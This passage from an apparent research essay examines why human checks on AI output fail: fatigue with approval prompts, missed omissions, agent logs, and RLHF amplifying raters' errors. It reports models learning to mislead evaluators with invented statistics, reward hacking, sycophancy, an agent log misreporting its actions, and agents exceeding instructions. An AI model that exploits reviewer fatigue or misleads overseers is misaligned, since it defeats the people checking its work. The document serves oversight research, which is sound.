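False alarms add up over the steps of a chain as they do over the items of a checklist, but a chain can be much longer. If an evaluator wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, a flawless chain of 100 steps has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>). To bring that down to 10%, the evaluator could wrongly flag only about one sound step in a thousand. (Independence is a simplification. If people raise false alarms mainly on chains that confuse them, fewer chains get one, but those chains get several.)

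False alarms also make real errors harder to find. If a 100-step chain contains one wrong step, and the evaluator has an 80% chance of catching it but also flags two sound steps on average, fewer than three in ten flags will be correct. Somebody then has to check every flag to find out which ones are.

The time needed also grows. The table below assumes that an evaluator takes 30 seconds to judge a single step and five seconds to compare two steps. The last two rows use the average lengths from *LongRCA Bench* and *ARBOR*.

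| Steps | Judging each step once | Comparing every pair of steps | Chance of a false alarm on a sound chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 18% |
| 100 | 50 minutes | 7 hours | 87% |
| 156 | 78 minutes | 17 hours | 96% |
| 392 | 3.3 hours | 106 hours | over 99.9% |

Nobody compares every pair. Evaluators rely on memory to tell them which earlier step matters, and working memory holds only about four items.

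Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse this trade-off mathematically. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but gives a true claim another chance to fail and leaves the evaluator less effort for each check. They show that several small checks can succeed where one big check would fail, provided that each small check is easy enough to make up for these drawbacks. Checking a random sample of steps saves time but can easily miss a single flaw. If a conference schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, an evaluator who checks ten at random will find the problem only a fifth of the time.

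### Errors that no single step reveals

A step can look sensible and still be wrong because of something the model wrote much earlier. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model solving a puzzle about who lives in which house made an assumption at step 66 and contradicted it at step 90. A process reward model, an AI trained to score individual steps, missed the contradiction and instead flagged step 112, where the first model had correctly dropped the assumption.

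People also have difficulty judging a reasoning step from the surrounding text alone. In a study by Li and colleagues, four experts judged flagged steps this way, and in 11 cases they couldn't decide whether the model had abandoned a line of reasoning that could still have worked. The researchers then showed them the earlier steps that the line depended on, along with the software's verdict, and the experts settled nine of the 11. They agreed with the software on seven, so the verdict may have swayed them, but the earlier steps probably helped.

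Later checks don't necessarily catch an early error either. In one travel-planning record from *LongRCA Bench*, an agent entered the price of one night's lodging as the price of two nights. It later corrected a mistake in the budget for food and activities, but the lodging error remained in the final itinerary. Someone who read only that correction would have seen the agent checking its sums carefully and missed the earlier error.

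William Saunders and colleagues at the research organization Ought (2020) tested *factored evaluation*, the extreme case in which no judge sees more than one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations as counterevidence. Each judge answered one question, such as whether these quotations supported this subclaim, or whether these subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. A claim passed only if every step did, and at least four people judged each step.

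The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judgments. At one setting, the method rejected 12 of the 24 true claims and accepted 9 of the 25 false ones. It was right on 28 of the 49 claims, barely better than chance. At the best setting, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, it accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the true ones. These arguments had only about four steps each.

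In eight of the nine cases where a false claim passed, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The reviewer was actually glad that the film's artistic take on history was spreading. The subclaims covered the film's politics, the ban and the reviewer's pleasure that the film was spreading, but none connected the pleasure with the politics. The second expert couldn't point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotations in reply.

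Splitting the argument up hurt true claims too. One review conveyed its approval through a whole paragraph describing the film's scenes, and no single sentence stated it, so no short quotation could show it. The experts' own errors in writing the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 wrong rejections, so not all of the mistakes were due to the splitting. The researchers expected larger arguments with simpler steps to do better. They might, but more steps would also give a judge more chances to reject a sound one.

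### Reading the record of what an agent did

The record of an AI agent's work mixes plans, clicks, web pages and the agent's own account of what happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft of how people review such records from an agent that works through a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm took part in each study.

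The researchers began with the agent's existing display, which lists the plan and every action alongside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The person and the agent together got this wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order when the cart contained only two, and the participant believed the log. Many participants found the record wordy and repetitive, and some had doubts about what the agent was doing but chose not to investigate.

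Next, the researchers tried shorter summaries of finished tasks. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the list took longer to use. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People's explanations are probably better evidence. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and it was reasonable except for the step that went wrong.

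For the final study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full display and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with each display.

| | Old display | New display | Hedges' *g* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
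| Confidence when people missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With so few participants, the estimates are very uncertain, and only the increase in confidence has a 95% interval that excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88).

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display because people accepted two good answers that they had wrongly rejected with the old one. The published averages work out to 13 of the 24 wrong answers caught with each display. People found errors faster with the new display, but they also felt surer about the ones they missed.

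The green check marks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a check mark even when the agent wrongly reported it as met. A real system would have the same weakness if it built its summary from the agent's claims.

### Does visible reasoning make readers critical?

A chain of thought gives readers something to check, but it can also persuade them. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 people. Each person saw an image and a short text about a moral situation, together with an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the chains of reasoning sound and planted a single type of error in the others. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

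| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
| --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% |
| A detail invented | 66.3% |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% |
| A necessary step or fact left out | 39.4% |

Readers were therefore fairly critical of what was on the page but much less critical of what was missing, like the judges in Ought's experiment. Since 15.5% of readers reported errors in sound reasoning, some of the 39.4% had probably not found the omission. Omissions were the most common error that Park and colleagues found in the unaltered reasoning of six AI models.

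Confident wording such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, yet readers' stated trust in the system hardly changed. People who agreed with the verdict also tended to report fewer errors. This may be a bigger problem for moral questions, on which readers already have opinions, than for arithmetic. The researchers asked everyone directly about errors, a reminder that people who read an AI's reasoning in daily life usually don't get.

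Reviewers may also have less reasoning to read in future. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Proofs that are too long for people

Human checking has reached its limits even in mathematics, where checking step by step should work best because every step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain of the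 proof but couldn't certify all of the computer calculations. The referees had the expertise and far more time than any rater gets, but an editor told Hales that they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the proof in 2005.

Philosophers had already argued about whether such a thing counts as a proof. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning roughly that a person can take it in and reproduce it. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko applied this idea to the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved with over a thousand hours of computer time. He argued that no mathematician had gone through every step, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that the computer was reliable, just as belief in a physics result rests on evidence about instruments.

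Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this doesn't make surveyability part of what a proof is. On his view, whether an output is correct is separate from whether people can feasibly check it. A proof that nobody can survey may be entirely correct, but the referees couldn't tell by reading whether the one they had was correct. Computers aren't the only reason proofs become hard to survey. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the original classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of journal pages, and a reader has to take much of it on trust.

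Hales responded to the referees by starting a project to write the whole proof in a formal language, so that a *proof assistant*, a program that tests every inference against the rules of logic, could check it. A large team finished in 2014, after 11 years. A proof assistant checks every step equally thoroughly, and its error rate per step is so close to zero that false alarms don't accumulate even over millions of steps. It also compares each step with everything the step depends on, so it catches a contradiction between step 66 and step 90.

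AI has made formal proofs much quicker to produce. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to produce OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof. People still have to check the formal statement because, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note, it may not match the original informal claim.

A mismatch can be easy to overlook. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Someone who assumes ordinary arithmetic may misread a formal statement that uses subtraction. A theorem can also be trivially true. "Every flow that meets conditions A and B reaches infinite speed" is true if no flow can meet both conditions, and the proof assistant will accept it.

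The two Navier–Stokes results differ in whether an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI proved that a fluid's speed can become infinite while a smooth outside force acts on it. The official prize problem allows such a force. Whether this can happen without a force is answered by a different theorem, which Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved in November with a great deal of help from AI, as the mathematician Terence Tao described that month. Computers can check both proofs, but only someone who understands the problem can tell which question each one answers.

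This takes far less work than refereeing the proof. The formal statement of the Kepler conjecture is only a few lines long, although a careful reader also has to check the definitions behind it. Most AI output has no formal statement, and the same kind of mismatch can go unnoticed. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price, and only two of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' twelve participants noticed. Checking the agent's arithmetic line by line would not have revealed the assumption.

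## What happens to oversight when a procedure cannot be followed

An evaluator who can't finish a checking procedure usually still has to hand in a decision, so they check what they can and then approve or reject the output anyway. Critics of such procedures make claims of very different strength:

1. The procedure catches fewer errors than its designers intended.
2. It catches fewer errors than a smaller procedure would.
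3. It leaves oversight worse than no procedure at all.

If a check should catch 90% of errors but catches only 14%, it falls far short of its design. That shortfall doesn't prove that the check is useless or that a smaller one would work better. It still catches some errors, and a smaller check might have caught even fewer.

### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code is an AI agent for programming. Until August 2026, by default it asked the user for approval before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced that default with an automatic check, and reports an experiment on how well people read these prompts.

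The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.)

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automatic check, an AI classifier that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

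The testers added very little to what the classifier caught. It blocked 800 commands that they approved, and they refused only six that it allowed. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the classifier still lets 11% of the commands through. That is 116 commands, of which the testers caught about 5%. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Some commands seem to be hard for both, much as two human checkers with the same training tend to miss the same errors.

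The testers also got worse during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. In everyday use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless. Late in a session, the testers were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than ordinary users are to refuse any command, though these are different groups of people.

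The everyday figures are weaker evidence than the experiment. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that could be because nearly all the commands are safe. Their response to plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to object when using the same tool. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas they usually have little reason to reject a routine command unless it is dangerous.

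There are good reasons not to take the 13.6% as the rate for developers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had no code at risk, and developers might look harder when their own database is about to be deleted.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, gives some reason to doubt this last point. Of the developers surveyed, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving AI agents. Those who did had 2.8 times the odds of approving actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers in safety-critical settings also reported more approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action. These results are self-reported, and careful people may be more willing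 to admit a lapse. But the results don't suggest that knowing the risks or having more at stake reliably makes people read the prompts.

The decline over a session is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say that it randomly assigned how many prompts a tester saw before the dangerous one. If the number depended on how people worked, those who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. But the decline fits older research on attention, such as Mackworth's finding that people missed more signals after the first half hour.

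The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own settings, so part of the difference may come from differences between the users who chose each setting.

Nobody has measured what a careful reader of these prompts would catch, so there is no exact figure for the shortfall. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, implies that it is large. There, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the company wrote that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". If that is right, careful people catch more than 83%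 of such actions. (Employees had themselves refused some of the 52, so that set of actions can't show how often people miss them.)

The weakest claim doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even if developers at work refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve 59% of them.

### When a smaller check catches more

One remedy is to ask people about fewer actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with 125 actions that an AI agent might propose, most of them deliberately hard to judge. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold proceed without review, and the rest go to a human reviewer.

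The simulated reviewer gets tired. If *ℓ* is the reviewer's load so far, counted in actions, the chance that they stop a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of actions they can review before their judgment starts to slip. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfect up to that point. At a load of 45 they are 20 over capacity, so they stop a dangerous action with probability 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. From 65 onwards they stop only one in five.

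Turan then varies the threshold to find the share of actions that the guard should send to the reviewer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25 actions, sending every action to the reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the best share is sent. That share is still 80 actions, more than three times the reviewer's capacity, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, while an action that nobody reviews always goes ahead. The model therefore supports leaving out the actions least likely to be dangerous, since reviewing them uses up attention that riskier actions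 need, but it doesn't support a rule that reviewers should never exceed their capacity.

Turan assumed the fatigue in this simulation rather than measuring it, and says the result follows from assuming a reviewer who gets steadily worse. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers during a break, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on. The label "dangerous" is also open to dispute. It reflects Turan's own judgment, and three AI models playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about the same actions (a kappa of 0.52).

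A simpler calculation shows what a smaller check needs in order to win. Suppose the full procedure catches a share *d*<sub>full</sub> of the dangerous actions. The smaller one shows the evaluator only a share *s* of the dangerous actions, but the evaluator catches a larger share of those, *d*<sub>small</sub>. The smaller procedure catches more if

*s* × *d*<sub>small</sub> > *d*<sub>full</sub>.

In Anthropic's study, fresh reviewers caught 17% of dangerous actions, reviewers late in a session caught 5%, and the overall rate was 13.6%. If a smaller check kept reviewers fresh, it would catch more than the late-session rate as long as it included more than 29% of the dangerous actions, which a fairly crude filter could do. To beat the overall rate, it would have to include more than 80% of them. Cutting the number of prompts therefore helps most when sessions are very long or when risky actions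 can be identified in advance.

#### Patent examiners with half the time

The patent examiners whom Naito cites got less time to review each application with every promotion. For an application on artificial intelligence, the US Patent Office gives an examiner 45.1 hours at pay grade 7 and 23.4 hours at pay grade 14. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so promoted examiners don't get easier ones.

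Frakes and Wasserman compared the share of applications that each examiner granted at different grades. That share rose by 10 to 19 percentage points between grades 7 and 14, depending on how the analysis separated promotion from experience. Experience alone doesn't explain the increase. Among examiners who stayed at one grade long enough, the grant rate fell, then jumped again at the next promotion. Pay rises that left the hours allowed per application unchanged didn't have this effect.

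The examiners cut back most on the slowest part of the job, which is rejecting inventions as obvious. An examiner often has to argue that combining several older documents would have been obvious. The share of rejections made on this ground fell by about five percentage points. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Among US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, those granted by grade 14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to be granted in both places than those granted by grade 7 examiners.

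The last two promotions also let examiners sign off more of their own work, which might have made them less careful. But grant rates had already risen at the earlier promotions, which did not give examiners more authority to sign off their own work.

So each application got less scrutiny than the rules call for, but examining fewer of them would not necessarily have been better. About 68% of applications in the data ended in a patent. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the share would fall by about 14 points, to 54%, if every examiner had the longer hours given to grade 7. Adding the largest estimate of the promotion effect gives a rate of about 73% at the shorter grade 14 hours. By these estimates, examiners turn away roughly 46% of applications when they work at the grade 7 pace and 27% at the grade 14 pace.

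Suppose the office has enough hours to examine either all its applications fast or half of them slowly. If it picked the half at random and granted the rest unread, it would reject 0.5 × 46% = 23% of all applications, compared with 27% if it examined them all fast. Fast review would do better by this measure, even though each application would get a worse review. The measure counts all rejections as correct, which they aren't. Slow review could do better if the office picked the more doubtful half, since it might then reject more than 27% of the total.

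The case for the smaller procedure is therefore strong when a half-finished check catches nothing, as with the evaluator who opened thirty sources and compared only three of them with the text, or when accuracy drops sharply under a heavy workload. It is weak when people who hurry still catch a good part of what they would have caught with more time.

Extra checking can also harm the rest of a person's work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on people who supervise automatic control systems, cites an experiment by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

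### Can a failing check be worse than none?

On its own, a check that stops 5% of dangerous actions is better than no check. It can only be worse overall if it weakens something else.

Suppose a company's other safeguards, such as backups and restricted permissions, would prevent half of the harm from an agent's dangerous commands. If approval prompts stop 13.6% of those commands, the share of harm that gets through should fall from 50% to 43%. But if managers rely on the prompts and let the other safeguards slip until they prevent only 40% of the harm, then 0.864 × 0.6, or 52%, gets through, and the company would have been safer without the prompts. Adding the prompts leaves the company worse off if the other safeguards slip by more than about eight percentage points. If the prompts stop only 5% of the commands, a slip of three points is enough.

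No experiment has compared organizations with a failing check to organizations with none. Anthropic had some of the data for this comparison, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts turned off, but it published no figures on harm in those sessions. The strongest claim, that a failing check is worse than none, rests on accounts of how a failing check might weaken other protections.

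#### Safeguards dropped because a person is there

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies nevertheless make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, because officials can point to the person overseeing it and feel safe without fixing the algorithm.

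Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts certain important decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company that adds a human signature can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated and that the restriction does not apply. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises presuming that a decision is automated when people rely heavily on the system. That presumption would rule out the company's argument when the signature is only a formality.

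The first step of Green's argument is better supported than the second, which depends on what an agency would have done without a human reviewer. If the agency would have tested the algorithm more strictly or abandoned it, having a reviewer made things worse. But the agency might instead have used the same algorithm with nobody checking it.

#### Skipped steps that nobody sees

Managers can make up for a missing step only if they know about it. A patent examiner who grants an application has to give essentially no justification, so the decision alone doesn't show how far the examiner searched. If the office formally dropped a step from the procedure, everyone would at least know what it no longer checks.

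Asking for more records doesn't necessarily help. Bainbridge notes that having operators log instrument readings is a traditional way to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is an extreme example. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) recounts that two days before the accident, workers tested valves on the emergency cooling water pipes and accidentally left them closed. No instrument in the control room showed this. When the main water supply failed, the emergency water couldn't get through. It later emerged that the workers had instructions to cut corners in testing the valves and documenting the tests, to save the plant's managers time and money.

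If nobody had carried out that test, the valves would presumably have been open. The badly executed check did direct damage, and the paperwork didn't show it. Most checks on AI output can't do damage this way, because reading a report doesn't change it. But an evaluator's approval can mislead much as the plant's test records did, if the next person takes it to mean that somebody checked the facts.

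#### Workarounds

People also disable checks that interrupt them too often. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission prompt. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. About 62% had used the setting that bypasses the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for this kind of command.

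*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents that damaged people's files. In 80 of them, the action went ahead under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a user may have to approve a setup script without seeing what it will do, so reading the prompt carefully hardly helps.

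These reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show whether turning off the prompts is more dangerous than clicking through them. Turning them off is no worse than never having had them, unless a manager or customer still believes that a person approves every command. Workarounds are better evidence for the claim about smaller procedures, since a developer who saw prompts only before irreversible actions would have less reason to disable them.

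#### Blame that falls on the evaluator

Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who protects an automated system by taking the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

At Three Mile Island, the operators misread the situation and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Newspaper headlines blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

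Elish sees the same pattern in the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona. A self-driving Uber car hit her while a safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The driver later faced a possible manslaughter charge, although anyone would have found the job hard to do well, since people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods. Green gives an example from Detroit, where officials blamed the people involved after police use of facial recognition went wrong.

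This is unfair to the evaluator, and it may make the next accident more likely. If investigators look no further than the person who clicked "approve", the organization can discipline or replace that person and keep the procedure, leaving the next evaluator with the same 15 seconds per case. Without an evaluator, the investigators would have to look at the people who built the system or decided to use it.

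Blaming the operator is probably the most convincing way a failing check could be worse than none, because it removes the pressure to fix the problem. But Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators get the blame or whether organizations then learn less. Investigators can also look beyond the operator. After Three Mile Island, one of the main recommendations was to pay more attention to how people and control systems work together.

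#### Loss of skill

Bainbridge was writing about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where operators watch an automatic system and take over if it fails. Skills fade when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may have become an inexperienced one. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator has to act, so the job takes more skill than normal.

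Operators need an up-to-date picture of what their plant is doing. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. A person who has to take over from a computer at short notice doesn't have that time. A developer who looks up from other work to approve an agent's two-hundredth command is in a similar position.

The first people to supervise an automatic plant had often run it by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations wouldn't have those skills. The same could happen with software. Today's senior engineers learned to judge code by writing it, and people who start their careers by approving an agent's code may not get that practice.

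Practice can't solve the problem of checking a computer that an organization installed because human judgment wasn't good enough for the job. Bainbridge calls deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept "an impossible task". TheoPhysEval came close to this situation when the AI's answers turned out to be more reliable than the specialists' answer key.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and put it more strongly, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. They also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries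 it out. They do not expect better explanations and logs to be enough, because reading those takes the same critical skills that people are losing.

Much of the research cited in this position paper is about people who use AI, not people who check it. Engineers who stop writing code because an agent writes it lose skill whether or not they approve the agent's commands. They might lose it faster without an approval step, since they would no longer look at the code. Loss of skill therefore makes a check weaker from year to year, but it doesn't make the check worse than having none. The exception is when an organization would have kept people doing the job if it hadn't trusted the human check.

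### The case for keeping a weak check

One use of a weak check is deterrence. An author who thinks a reviewer may look up the references has a reason to remove the invented ones first. This works on people, and only while they believe someone might look. It does not prevent mistakes that neither the author nor the AI has noticed.

A weak check also leaves a record of who approved what and when. This helps an investigator trace an error only if the record distinguishes what the evaluator checked from what they didn't reach. An entry such as "approved, sources not checked" is useful, but "approved" alone can be worse than no entry, as the test records at Three Mile Island suggest.

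Weak checks do catch some errors. Six of Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command that the classifier would have allowed. Patent examiners given the least time still reject about a quarter of applications. Green discusses child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who helped families by overriding many of the mistaken recommendations from a tool that scores the risk to a child.

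Green accepts that governments shouldn't simply remove human oversight, and proposes putting the burden of proof on agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can carry out the oversight it plans. The public would then review that case before the agency could go ahead. An agency that wanted to rely on approval prompts would have to produce a figure like Anthropic's 13.6% in advance and explain why it was good enough.

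## When evaluators' mistakes are used to train models

An error that a rater misses while comparing answers for training can affect what the model writes from then on, whereas one that a reviewer misses in a finished report at first affects only that report. The comparison records only which answer the rater chose, not whether the rater liked an invented statistic or never checked it.

### From a slight preference to a habit

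Suppose a model can give either a correct, plainly written answer or a wrong one made persuasive by confident wording and a made-up figure. Suppose also that raters would choose the correct answer if they had enough time, but when hurried they choose the wrong one in 60% of comparisons.

The reward model turns these choices into scores. In the usual method, called the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

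P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

To fit a 60% preference, the reward model has to score the persuasive answer ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher. Developers then train the model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If *β* is the strength of that penalty, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the persuasive answer by

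e<sup>0.41/*β*</sup> = 1.5<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

Say the model originally gave the persuasive wrong answer 10% of the time and the plain right one 90% of the time:

| Strength of the penalty (*β*) | Odds multiplied by | Wrong answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 87% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.7% |

A hurried reviewer comparing the two answers would pick the wrong one 60% of the time. Training can make the model give the wrong answer close to 100% of the time, because that answer always has the higher score. The model then gives it to users who have nothing to compare it with.

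In real training, reward models learn from many kinds of comparison, including easy ones where raters notice the mistake and mark it down, so some pressure towards accuracy remains. The example applies to errors that raters consistently overlook.

Researchers call the general problem *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes invented references as an unusually clean case, because people can't tell them from real ones without checking, which is "the expensive step that preference pipelines skip". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) covers another case, a model's tendency to agree with what the user already believes.

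### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training of this kind makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem.

The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. They built one from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model for programming. People in a pilot study had judged programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest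 tests for each problem.

Then 35 freelancers judged the answers and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 16 minutes to read at an average speed, so evaluators reading at that speed could not finish a typical passage in the time allowed.

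| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Across all outputs, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance.

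This happened because the outputs changed, not because evaluators made less effort. They used the full three minutes on both the trained and untrained models' answers, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. In one case the trained model backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs were also more tangled, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, yet its errors were easier to catch.

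#### What a later review found

The paper presented this as an accidental effect of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant part of the results.

During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its average length, so the model usually couldn't have found the right answer. The reward models scored each argument without the passage, using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could reward only what sounded right. Training this way could improve little except the model's persuasiveness.

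Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the question-answering experiment using the general reward, with the full passages restored. Accuracy now rose with the reward. They had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, and those changes also affected the result. When they cut the passages again, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the task-specific version. They looked only briefly at the programming task, where the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

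The original researchers replied that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. Withholding the passage is a reasonable way to model a hurried rater. But the paper hadn't mentioned either choice, so a reader would have assumed the set-up was standard.

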